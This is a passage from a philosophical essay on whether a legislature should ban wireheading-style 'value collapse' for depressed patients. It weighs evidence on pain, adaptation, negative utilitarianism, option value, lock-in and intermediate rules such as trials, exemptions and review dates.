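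But she is one person, and she has been like this all her life. Her case shows that someone can grow up almost without anxiety and still love her family, but it doesn't show that a clinic could give Ana the same temperament at forty without changing anything else about her. *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post about the profile, points out that it is also unclear how much of her good nature comes from her genes. Her condition also has drawbacks, as she forgets words in the middle of sentences and has scars on her arms and hands.

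Nobody can yet buy a treatment that reproduces Cameron's condition. Mikaeili and colleagues report that drug companies have spent twenty years developing drugs that block FAAH, and that none is in clinical use. One caused a fatal brain illness in a trial, apparently by acting on something other than FAAH.

### Children who felt no pain

People born entirely unable to feel pain have a much harder time. In 2006, the geneticist James Cox and his colleagues described six such children from three families in northern Pakistan. All had injured their lips or tongues by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The boy who first drew the researchers' attention put knives through his arms in street performances. He died as a young teenager after jumping off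 a roof.

These children had normal intelligence, could feel touch and warmth, and still cared about things. They injured themselves because they lacked a warning, whereas a collapsed patient could receive every warning and be indifferent to all of them. The children's injuries are therefore a good argument against removing pain without replacing the information it carries, which Pearce also opposes. They don't give much reason to deny Ana relief, because she could lose her depression and still pull her hand away from the stove.

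More selective relief of physical pain may be possible. The children's mutations disable a channel called Nav1.7, which nerves use to signal pain. *CRISPR*, a 2025 review of gene editing for anaesthetists, describes an experiment in which researchers injected mice near the lower spine with a treatment that turned down the gene for this channel. The treatment reduced pain for a long time in three tests without affecting the animals' movement. If something similar worked in people, patients in severe chronic pain could get relief without any change to their values.

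### How much can people bear?

Defenders of a ban might argue, with some truth, that people can bear far more than they expect. In 2005, Jason Riis and his colleagues asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people to record their moods for a week, and found little difference in mood between the groups. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues published a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed and often communicate by moving their eyes. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy.

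Other studies are less encouraging. Richard Lucas followed more than 900 people in Germany and Britain who became disabled, and reported in 2007 that their satisfaction with life fell markedly and hardly recovered over the following years. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and two colleagues, 29 people who had been paralysed within the past year rated their happiness at an average of 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group. People usually cite this study for the familiar claim, which HedWeb repeats, that people paralysed in accidents are as happy six months later as they were before, but its findings don't support that claim.

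Surveys also miss the people who coped worst. Only 91 of the 168 people whom Bruno's team approached replied, and the very unhappy may have been less likely to answer. Nobody can survey those who killed themselves. These studies are also weak evidence about Ana, because most of them concern people whose bodies failed while their capacity for enjoyment remained. A man who can't walk may adapt by coming to enjoy chess, but depression takes away the enjoyment that this kind of adaptation requires. Ana has also had forty years to get used to her depression.

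Even if Ana could bear another ten years of suffering, that wouldn't justify making her do so. A thief who steals a man's leg brace can't defend himself by predicting that his victim will get used to limping. People's ability to bear suffering matters more when they choose it, as marathon runners do, or when nobody can prevent it. If a legislature isn't sure how much Ana can bear, that uncertainty counts against the ban, because she will suffer if the legislature guesses wrong.

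### How much change can a mind survive?

"Human tolerance" could also mean how much a mind can change and remain sound. In that sense, uncertainty is a better reason for caution, because a patient whose mind is damaged may be unable to say what went wrong. Mania, for example, takes away people's critical judgement, as HedWeb notes.

*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay sympathetic to induced happiness, describes how a person might get there gradually. It distinguishes fast euphoria, the excited kind that stimulants produce, from the calmer kind produced by opioids or a massage. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing at the time. People on methamphetamine can spend tens of hours gambling or playing the same game, and their other interests fade. Fast euphoria can also narrow a person's sense of self to the next few hours, so that saving for retirement seems like doing a favour for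 a stranger. This is partly speculation, but it suggests that a clinic that set out to provide change 2 could end up causing something close to change 4.

The same essay reports a 2007 study by Peter Kuppens which suggests that a single setting wouldn't suit everyone. About 30 per cent of people tended to feel good when they were full of energy, another 30 per cent when they were calm, and for the rest there was no connection between energy and feeling good. The same current might therefore make one patient pleasantly busy and another restless.

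The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. A convert who enters a monastery may replace most of what he cares about and remain sane, while a manic man may keep all his old interests and bankrupt his family in a week. It would be better to test what a patient can still do, such as remember a promise, admit a mistake, notice that her brother is unhappy, and refuse something pleasant because of its consequences next year. Cameron would lose a mark for her bad memory but easily pass the rest. Ana could take these tests at each step of change 2, and the clinic could turn the setting down if she began to fail. Change 4 makes her fail nearly all of them by definition, so uncertainty about how much change a mind can take isn't much of an argument for or against that change.

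### Sour grapes

People often say that life would be shallow without suffering, but they may think so because they have never had the option of a life without it. Jon Elster studied this tendency in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it adjusts, without the person noticing, to what she can get. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, and with learning from experience. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available, as the fox's presumably would if he could reach the grapes.

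Anaesthesia gave people an alternative to surgical pain. When it arrived in the 1840s, some doctors objected that pain was a natural part of surgery, but hardly anyone now asks to have an amputation without anaesthesia. By contrast, many widows who could get sedatives for their grief don't want them, or want them only for the first few nights. They still accept grief when they have an alternative, though sedatives are a rather poor one. So it would be wrong either to dismiss all acceptance of suffering as sour grapes or to take it all at face value.

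Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, objects that when disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, others often dismiss this as an adaptive preference. She points out that nearly everyone's preferences adapt to their circumstances, and that we call this a defect only when we already think the circumstances are bad. A critic therefore needs an independent reason to think they are bad. That reason is easy to find for depression, because depressed people themselves say how bad it is, but much harder to find for an ordinary life that mixes pleasure and pain.

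A wirehead's defenders might borrow her argument and say that we dismiss his contentment only because we have already decided that wireheading is bad. But disabled people can and do complain about pain, stairs and other people's pity, so when they are glad of their lives overall, that is some evidence that their lives are good. If a wirehead's values have collapsed, he would approve of whatever had happened to him. An ordinary person's acceptance of suffering may have no better origin than the wirehead's contentment, but that person can still change their mind when a remedy such as ether is invented.

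In his interview with Joy, Pearce makes a sweeping version of the sour-grapes charge. He calls pleasure morally corrupting because it persuades people to accept a world full of pain and to have children in it. If he is right, the far happier people he hopes to create would be even worse judges of suffering. It also matters who accepts the suffering, since Ana doesn't accept her depression and the legislators who would call suffering worthwhile aren't the ones going through it.

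### Refusing an end to pain

Yudkowsky has written twice about why people might refuse. In *Serious Stories* (2009), he observes that stories worth reading are about people in trouble, and worries that a life in which nothing could go wrong would not be worth telling. He would gladly get rid of the kind of pain that breaks people, but he has doubts about removing the rest.

In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human spaceship meets two alien species. One eats most of its own conscious children and considers this good. The other has abolished suffering and proposes to free humans from bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. It is especially worried about human children, who feel pain without having agreed that pain is worthwhile. Yudkowsky wrote two endings, and in one of them humanity gives in. In the other, which he labels the true one, the crew blows up a star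 to cut the aliens off from the other human worlds, killing everyone in that system who can't escape in time.

The happy aliens see the humans and the child-eaters as much alike, since each species defends a cruelty it grew up with. The humans have a decent answer for adults, but a weaker one for their children. However, the aliens want to change people who have refused. A right to refuse such a change doesn't give anyone a right to stop Ana from accepting it, and someone who sympathises with the crew might well think she should decide for herself.

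The worry about stories also seems to assume that trouble must hurt. Cameron's life has been more eventful than many people's, with a road accident and the end of a first marriage. In the shifted column of the earlier table, the woman can still quarrel with her brother and be worse off for it. A more troubling case is one where he dies and she feels only a little less wonderful than usual. Many people would think that she ought to be devastated, and would turn down any setting at which they wouldn't be. That is a good reason to set one's own mood lower than Pearce would like, but it is no better a reason to stop somebody else than it is to tell the widow to throw away her sedatives.

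### Does extreme suffering come first?

Some philosophers think suffering matters more than happiness. Karl Popper wrote in 1945 that one person's pain can't be outweighed by another's pleasure, and suggested that governments aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Pearce goes further. As a "lexical" negative utilitarian, he compares outcomes by how much suffering they contain and considers happiness only if the suffering is equal, just as we alphabetize words by their second letter only if their first letters match.

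This view counts against the answer that relief is enough. After change 1 Ana would still grieve when there was cause, so she would suffer a little, while collapse would end her suffering entirely. Her brother's unhappiness at losing her could make relief the better choice again, unless the clinic treated him too. Even in Pearce's ideal world, where nobody suffers, the tie-breaker would favour whichever life was more pleasant, and that might be the wirehead's. Pearce's preference for a varied life therefore depends heavily on his practical reasons.

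The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, raised by R. N. Smart in 1958, is that if the only aim is to minimise suffering, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. Pearce replies that he isn't planning any such thing, and that negative utilitarians should want a blissful future because even slight disappointment is a form of suffering. This explains why they would prefer bliss to ordinary life, but not why they would prefer it to an empty world, which would also contain no disappointment.

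A milder view gives absolute priority only to suffering beyond some threshold, such as torture. It doesn't imply that we should kill everyone to prevent headaches. But critics such as Toby Ord object that wherever the threshold is, tiny differences around it matter far too much. If it were at a wellbeing level of −9, moving one person from −9.1 to −8.9 would take priority over curing a million people at −8.9.

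It seems more reasonable to give suffering extra weight without making it absolute, and even a little extra weight can matter to a ban. Suppose that 50 people would collapse their values in despair although relief would have helped them, and that 100 others would choose collapse because no relief works for them. By their present desires, as in the earlier welfare table, relief scores 6, collapse −1 and depression −4. Count every point below zero *k* times. A ban on collapse then benefits each of the 50 by 6 + *k* and costs each of the 100 3*k*, so it does more good than harm if

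$$50(6 + k) > 300k, \qquad \text{that is, if } k < 1.2$$

The ban is narrowly justified if suffering counts the same as happiness, but it does more harm than good if suffering counts one and a half times as much. With 300 despairing applicants instead of 50, the ban would be justified however heavily suffering was weighted, because collapse itself scores below zero on this measure.

A legislature could avoid this trade by exempting people for whom every gentler treatment has failed. The exemption would protect the 50 without abandoning the 100, as long as doctors could tell the two groups apart. Doctors would have to be careful, because severely depressed people are often certain, sometimes wrongly, that nothing will ever help them.

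## Can uncertainty justify a permanent ban, or only a delay?

Doctors may get better at identifying depressed patients whom a gentler treatment could still help. A legislature that expects to know more in ten years has a reason to put off decisions it can't reverse. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until we know more "option value", or sometimes "quasi-option value", because "option value" has other meanings in economics. The idea goes back to two 1974 papers: Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by Claude Henry.

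The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government knows fairly well what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest is worth, because the forest may contain valuable genetic information. The usual cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it permanently. This leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now, finding out what is in it, and then deciding.

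The third plan can't do worse than keeping the forest permanently, because a government that waits can always go on keeping it. Option value therefore counts against a permanent ban as well as against immediately permitting something irreversible. This assumes that the later decision will be at least as sensible as today's. A legislature that expected its successors to be corrupt, or to have collapsed their own values, might prefer to bind them with a permanent ban.

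### Permit, ban or wait?

Suppose a clinic offers a permanent change, and a legislature counts its effects over the next 100 years. If the change is good, it gains 1 point a year compared with no change. If it is bad, it loses 3 points a year and nobody can undo it. Let *p* be the chance that it is good. The legislature can permit it now, or wait *T* years, learn the answer, and then permit it only if it is good:

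$$\text{permit now} = 100\,[\,p - 3(1-p)\,] \qquad\qquad \text{wait} = p\,(100 - T)$$

| Policy | Value if *p* = 0.5 | Value if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | −100 | 60 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Wait ten years and learn the answer | 45 | 81 |
| Wait forty years and learn the answer | 30 | 54 |
| Run a reversible one-year trial that gives the answer | 48.5 | 89.7 |

At even odds, permitting the change now is the worst policy. A permanent ban avoids the loss, but a ten-year wait is better because it also keeps an even chance of 90 good years. The trial is slightly better than the wait. If the change is good, the trial year is the first of 100 good years, and if it is bad, the patients lose 3 points and stop. The trial is therefore worth 50 − 1.5 = 48.5 points on average.

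If the change has a 90 per cent chance of being good, a permanent ban gives up 60 points. Waiting ten years is still better than permitting the change now, but waiting more than about 33 years is worse, even if the delay is certain to answer the question.

Option value often matters less than the accuracy of the other estimates. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but other questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. Here, the chance to wait ten years and learn adds 45 points to the value of the best immediate choice when *p* is 0.5, and 21 points when *p* is 0.9. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 160 points to the value of permitting now. A legislature might therefore do better to find out how often relief fails than to refine its analysis of the value of waiting.

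The mathematics is also less settled for some changes than for others. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. Later economists doubted that it holds widely when people can choose how much to do and the benefits are not linear. Narain and colleagues argue that it does, with a few rather special exceptions. Value collapse is close to all-or-nothing, so the original result fits it well enough. The clinic can raise a patient's baseline mood by degrees, but it can also lower it again, so there is less need to wait.

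### Learning that needs patients

If ten years pass and nobody learns anything, the wait is worth much less. At even odds, the legislature is back where it started and keeps the ban, which is worth 0. At a 90 per cent chance, it permits the change ten years late and gets 54 points instead of 60. If the chance of learning the answer in that time is *q*, the wait is worth

$$81q + 54(1-q) = 54 + 27q$$

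This exceeds 60 only if *q* is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Uncertainty justifies delaying a probably good change only if the legislature has a decent chance of reducing that uncertainty.

It also matters whether people can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish learning that is independent of the irreversible act from learning that depends on it. Botanists can test a forest's plants for medicines without clearing the forest, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger. How much action is justified depends on how quickly the information comes, since a few exploratory wells may reveal almost as much as developing the whole oilfield.

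Much of the relevant research is like the botanists'. Better treatments for depression would leave fewer people with any reason to want collapse, and so would Pearce's alternative to wireheading, if it works. Researchers can also follow patients who have had changes 1 and 2. But they can't hear from people who have been collapsed and restored without volunteers. If a legislature bans collapse until more is known, and also bans every trial of it, the ban may prevent the learning that was supposed to justify it. The legislature's result at even odds in the table then falls from 48.5 to 0. This supports allowing trials with a few carefully chosen volunteers, but not opening the clinic to everyone.

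### What the sums leave out

Nobody knows the chance *p* that value collapse is good for people, and it isn't clear what evidence would support one figure over another. With the numbers above, permitting now beats a permanent ban once *p* exceeds 0.75, so legislators who guess 0.7 and 0.8 will vote differently. The case for a short wait is stronger. If ten years would settle the question, waiting beats both permitting now and banning forever for any *p* between zero and about 0.97. OECD adds that waiting can help even when nobody can state the probabilities, because researchers may learn what they are. But the legislature would still have to guess how likely it is to learn anything and how harmful a bad change would be.

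There may also be no fact to learn. Research can show whether constant pleasure fades after five years or damages memory, but it isn't clear that it can show whether pleasure is the only thing worth having. If two people know everything about collapsed patients and still disagree about that, another decade of scans won't settle it. OECD concludes that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. A defender of the ban could answer that people need time to make up their minds, even if there is nothing to discover. That is reasonable, but the delay needs a limit, because people have been arguing about pleasure since Epicurus.

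The people harmed by a delay are often not the ones who benefit from it. Suppose a woman has eight years to live and the change has a 90 per cent chance of being good. Permitting it now is worth 4.8 points to her. A ten-year wait is worth nothing to her, even if later patients gain a great deal, because she would die before it ended. At even odds, permitting the change now would be worth −8 points to her, so she would have little reason to object to the delay. Her objection is strongest when the change is probably good, as relief from depression is.

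Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. Arrow and Fisher, whom Fisher and Hanemann quote, warned that an irreversible act may still be worth doing, since irreversibility only reduces the benefits weighed against the costs. Ana's lost decade should therefore be counted along with the values she might lose.

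Finally, the trial in the table is reversible by assumption. A trial of change 4 is reversible only if somebody else ends it, and that person could fail to do so. The clinic might go bankrupt, or a court might accept the patient's own plea to be left alone. If a bad change has a chance *r* of becoming permanent in this way, it costs 300 points instead of 3, and at even odds the trial is worth

$$48.5 - 148.5r$$

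A ten-year wait that settles the question without a trial is better if *r* is above about 2.4 per cent. If *r* is above about 33 per cent, even a permanent ban is better.

### Suber on tools that arrive before knowledge

In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), the philosopher Peter Suber writes mainly about artificial persons that can read and rewrite their own code, but he thinks human beings will face the same questions once their tools are precise enough. He expects precise tools to arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them, because it is easier to manipulate a brain than to understand one. In the meantime, a person could make a mistake that harms her severely and irrevocably, and that leaves her unable to understand or repair the damage.

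Uncertainty supports a temporary restriction much better than a permanent one, because the risk falls as people learn more about what the tools do, and the justification for interfering weakens with it. This suggests lifting the restriction when doctors can predict what a change will do. But some objections to collapse would remain even then, since a technician could collapse Ana's values exactly as planned.

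Suber finds that people's intuitions about irrevocable harm conflict, and he doesn't argue for a ban. Most people would grab a man about to step onto Mill's unsafe bridge, but most would also let an 85-year-old with cancer refuse chemotherapy and have a shorter, more comfortable life. The power to rewrite oneself makes both liberty and protection more important, because it is a valuable new freedom and a new way to get hurt.

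Suber looks for a tie-breaker in what Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. An alcoholic may want a drink and also want not to want it. If she could edit herself, she could delete the craving, and anyone who stopped her would be forcing her to keep it. But she could also delete her wish to quit, along with the shame that goes with it. Suber concludes that the power to edit oneself serves whichever desire is stronger, so it doesn't settle the matter. He does think that competent artificial persons would deserve the same respect for their odd and risky choices as competent people do.

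Suber is also relaxed about what he calls "desire surfing", in which a person pursues one desire, changes herself along the way, and acquires a second desire, whose pursuit leads her to a third. This is close to the drift by endorsed steps that worries Dearnaley. Suber thinks that if she consented at every step and hurt nobody else, there is much less basis for condemning the outcome. After all, many sensible adults have become something they would have deplored at twenty. He makes an exception if botched surgery produced the new desire, because the consent that followed would rest on a mistake. His defence fits change 3 better than change 4, because collapse ends the succession of desires.

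Suber doesn't think that keeping a back-up copy of a person's old values as a safeguard solves the ethical problem. If she is competent and content in her new condition, restoring her against her will is like "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim. If the change has made her incompetent, people may be justified in restoring her so that she can choose again. Suber's signs of competence include appreciating the risks of one's options and giving them proper weight. If Ana's values had collapsed, she might still recite the facts about her brother, but she couldn't give them any weight, so she would seem to be incompetent by this standard.

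### Would a permanent ban fix people's values?

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, wants to keep society's options open on a much larger scale. He thinks people have almost no idea what the best possible future would look like, and that committing to one vision of it today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can find its way to a very good future. In viatopia, many moral views flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. It might take the form of a "long reflection", a period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what is worth wanting.

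A long reflection could include a ban on value collapse. In the worked example, a century of reflection would use up all 100 years and be worth nothing. Over 10,000 years, a perfectly informed legislature could expect 5,000 points at even odds, and one that reflected for a century first could expect 4,950. The longer the future, the smaller the proportion lost to the delay. But the whole loss still falls on people who live during the first century, and for some of them it is a lifetime of misery. They could reasonably ask why relief, which hardly anyone expects to be a mistake, should wait until the reflection on collapse is over.

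Mass collapse would be a clear case of what philosophers of the long-term future call lock-in. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by MacAskill in the same series, takes its definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society is locked in at a given moment if there was real doubt about its long-run outcome before that moment and much less afterwards. MacAskill lists self-modification as one route to lock-in. For example, a zealot might make himself unable to doubt his religion, or make himself want to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to.

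By this definition, a permanent ban could be a lock-in too. Past laws have rarely lasted, because rulers die and their successors want other things. MacAskill argues that new technology could remove those limits. A government could train an AI to understand a constitution, give it the power to enforce the text, and store copies of the original to consult in disputes. Parents who could choose their children's values might also raise a generation that never thought of objecting to the ban.

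A temporary ban can become permanent. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for only ten years but use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An agency that polices brain implants could similarly use its first decade to stop anyone from collecting evidence against the ban.

Still, a permanent ban on collapse would lock in much less than mass collapse would. People under the ban would be stuck with the law, but they could change their religion, fall out of love with novels, or come to reject the values behind the ban. A permanent ban on all self-modification would lock in more, because it would rule out treatments that might help people think and feel more clearly. A ban on making one's beliefs unshakeable, by contrast, would keep people able to change their minds. This suggests forbidding changes that leave a person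 unable to reconsider them. Such a rule would cover collapse and the zealot's certainty, but not a love of contemplation that Ana could later outgrow. A legislature that accepted this reasoning would also have to let its successors reconsider the law.

Lasting effects are not necessarily bad. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have extremely persistent effects, but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that they would predictably change the expected value of the future. Narrowing the range of possible futures might leave the average where it was. Similarly, in the worked example, when *p* is 0.75, permitting the change forever and banning it forever are both worth exactly 0, so neither is worse on average. But a ten-year wait that settles the question is worth 67.5. The objection is a good reason not to panic about lock-in as such, but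 it doesn't reduce the value of learning.

### Wireheading across a society

Some arguments for a ban have nothing to do with what is good for the patient. In an essay on wireheading as a danger to civilisation, Turchin and a co-author worry that widespread wireheading could lead to a slow decline, in which wireheads have few children, neglect their health and stop maintaining the things that everybody depends on. They think the technology is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

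Societies have survived alcohol, opium and gambling because, Turchin argues, past addictions either spread slowly enough for people to respond or affected only a small part of the population. Wireheading might spread too fast for people to respond and affect much more of the population. The dangerous version would be easy to use and seem harmless at first, and its users would gradually move to higher doses while encouraging their friends to join them. It might also spread as information alone, such as instructions for adjusting an implant people already had for another reason. The essay also gives the example of a gut bacterium that makes a euphoric drug, which carriers would gladly pass on.

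The evidence that wireheads would neglect themselves to death is mixed. Turchin points out that Olds and Milner's rats didn't starve, or at least that nobody measured whether they would have. In a 1976 experiment, monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants almost around the clock. Most of those on cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, but three of the five on diethylpropion survived the whole month. Since large doses of stimulants are poisonous, these deaths are weak evidence about the effects of a current that only produces pleasure. Turchin also mentions two protections. Most people who know about hard drugs don't try them, and people who chase many different pleasures end up living fairly ordinary lives.

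If the danger is that wireheading would spread faster than society could adapt, slowing it down is a natural response. A permanent ban would need the further claim that society could never adapt, which is hard to support if machines might one day do the maintenance. Strict laws could also do harm. Turchin reports that J. Taylor, who favours cheap and safe wireheading, warns that too much regulation would feed a black market, where people who can't get a licensed implant might buy a "dirty" one with a higher risk of infection and bleeding in the brain. Taylor would instead legally limit the strength of stimulation and have devices switch off from time to time. But a strength that barely cheers one patient might overwhelm another, and people, including the woman with the dial, have long tampered with limiters.

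### Rules between a ban and free choice

The numbers would be different for an exemption limited to people whom no gentler treatment has helped, because they have less to lose. Suppose such a patient has forty years to live, and a good change would gain her 3 points a year while a bad one would lose her 1. If the two are equally likely, permitting the change now is worth 40 points to her and a permanent ban is worth 0. A ten-year wait is worth 45 if it is sure to settle whether the change is good. If the wait has only an even chance of settling this, and she gets the change after ten years unless it has proved bad, the wait is worth 37.5, so she should have the change now.

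Rules for exemptions can be too strict or too loose. If they require a patient to try every treatment first, she may spend ten years qualifying. If they are loose, a clinic that profits from value collapse has no reason to look hard for alternatives. Constant pleasure might also be cheaper than lifelong care, and an insurer or an exhausted family could then make a patient feel she ought to apply.

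A waiting period requires much less of doctors, who only have to check whether the patient comes back after six months still wanting the change. It would stop a man who applies the week after his wife's funeral. It wouldn't stop someone whose depression distorts her judgement for years, because she would still want the change six months later, and it would make her suffer in the meantime to prove that she means it. A short wait is therefore a sensible way to catch impulsive requests, but making it longer would not necessarily prevent more mistakes.

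Trials with a fixed end date can guard against some mistakes that waiting can't. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Devil's Offers* compares them to changing the screen resolution in Windows XP, which went back to the old setting after a few seconds in case the user could no longer see the screen. Suber describes a similar safeguard, in which a person sets a time limit on certain changes. He compares another precaution to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before he listened to the Sirens. Odysseus depended on his crew as well as the rope. Similarly, a trial of value collapse needs somebody outside the clinic to enforce the end date, and a second person ready to act if the first dies or loses the will to do it.

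Ending the trial might be unpleasant for both patient and doctor, since the doctor would have to take away the only thing she cared about while she begged to keep it. Turchin warns that people may crave the stimulation afterwards, which could distort a restored patient's verdict. A one-year trial may also be too short to reveal damage that takes ten years to appear. And unless the rules require a gap between trials long enough for the craving to fade, she could repeat them back to back for the rest of her life.

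A document like a psychiatric advance directive could give the person who ends a trial some authority to do so. In an advance directive, a patient who is well states how she wants doctors to treat her if she later becomes too ill to judge for herself. Some directives ask doctors to treat her even if she refuses at the time. Ana could sign an instruction to restore her after a year, whatever she said by then. Suber imagines a similar "living will", and says that the person must define a botched change clearly enough for the restoration to be more her will than anybody else's.

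A restored Ana, like a recovered psychiatric patient, could say whether the directive served her well. But the comparison is imperfect, because a patient with mania usually has some ordinary concerns left for a doctor to appeal to, while a collapsed patient has none. A directive may also be out of date. If change 3 really had shown Ana something worth knowing about contemplation, an instruction she wrote before learning it would still force her back. One version of a person would then be overruling another, a general problem Suber calls self-paternalism. If directives are binding, a convinced hedonist can also write one that forbids anyone ever to restore him. Directives can help people who want a way back, but they don't settle whether a legislature should require one.

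Limits on numbers answer Turchin's worry more directly than any of these. If only one person in a thousand can be collapsed at any time, plenty of people will be left to notice problems, care for the patients and change the law. The limit has to apply to the total, not to each year's intake. If 1 per cent of the remaining population collapsed every year and nobody came back, the share after fifty years would be

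$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Somebody would also have to decide who gets the places. An auction would favour the rich, and a lottery would ignore need. Giving the places to those who suffer most seems fairest, but it would fill the trials with desperate people, and their approval might be poor evidence of what collapse would do for anybody else. A limit is also unjust to the next person in the queue, who is refused for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

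A legislature could set a date for reviewing whatever mixture of rules it chose. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends requiring major new laws and institutions to be renewed after a set time, especially where people don't yet have the wisdom to know what is right. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should naturally expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. The interim agreements helped because they let countries other than the United States join without accepting the first terms forever. Opponents of a ban on collapse might put up with a temporary one for the same reason.

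Review dates have weaknesses too. Legislators can renew a law every decade without examining it. If they would renew it whatever the evidence, they may just prefer the world they know, which is the bias the reversal tests are meant to expose. A deadlocked parliament could also let a ban expire by accident. Even a month's lapse could matter more than twenty years of careful renewals, because nobody can undo the change the ban was meant to prevent. A legislature could guard against this by keeping the ban in force for a year after a failed vote, continuing the trials, and requiring members to vote again before the year ends.
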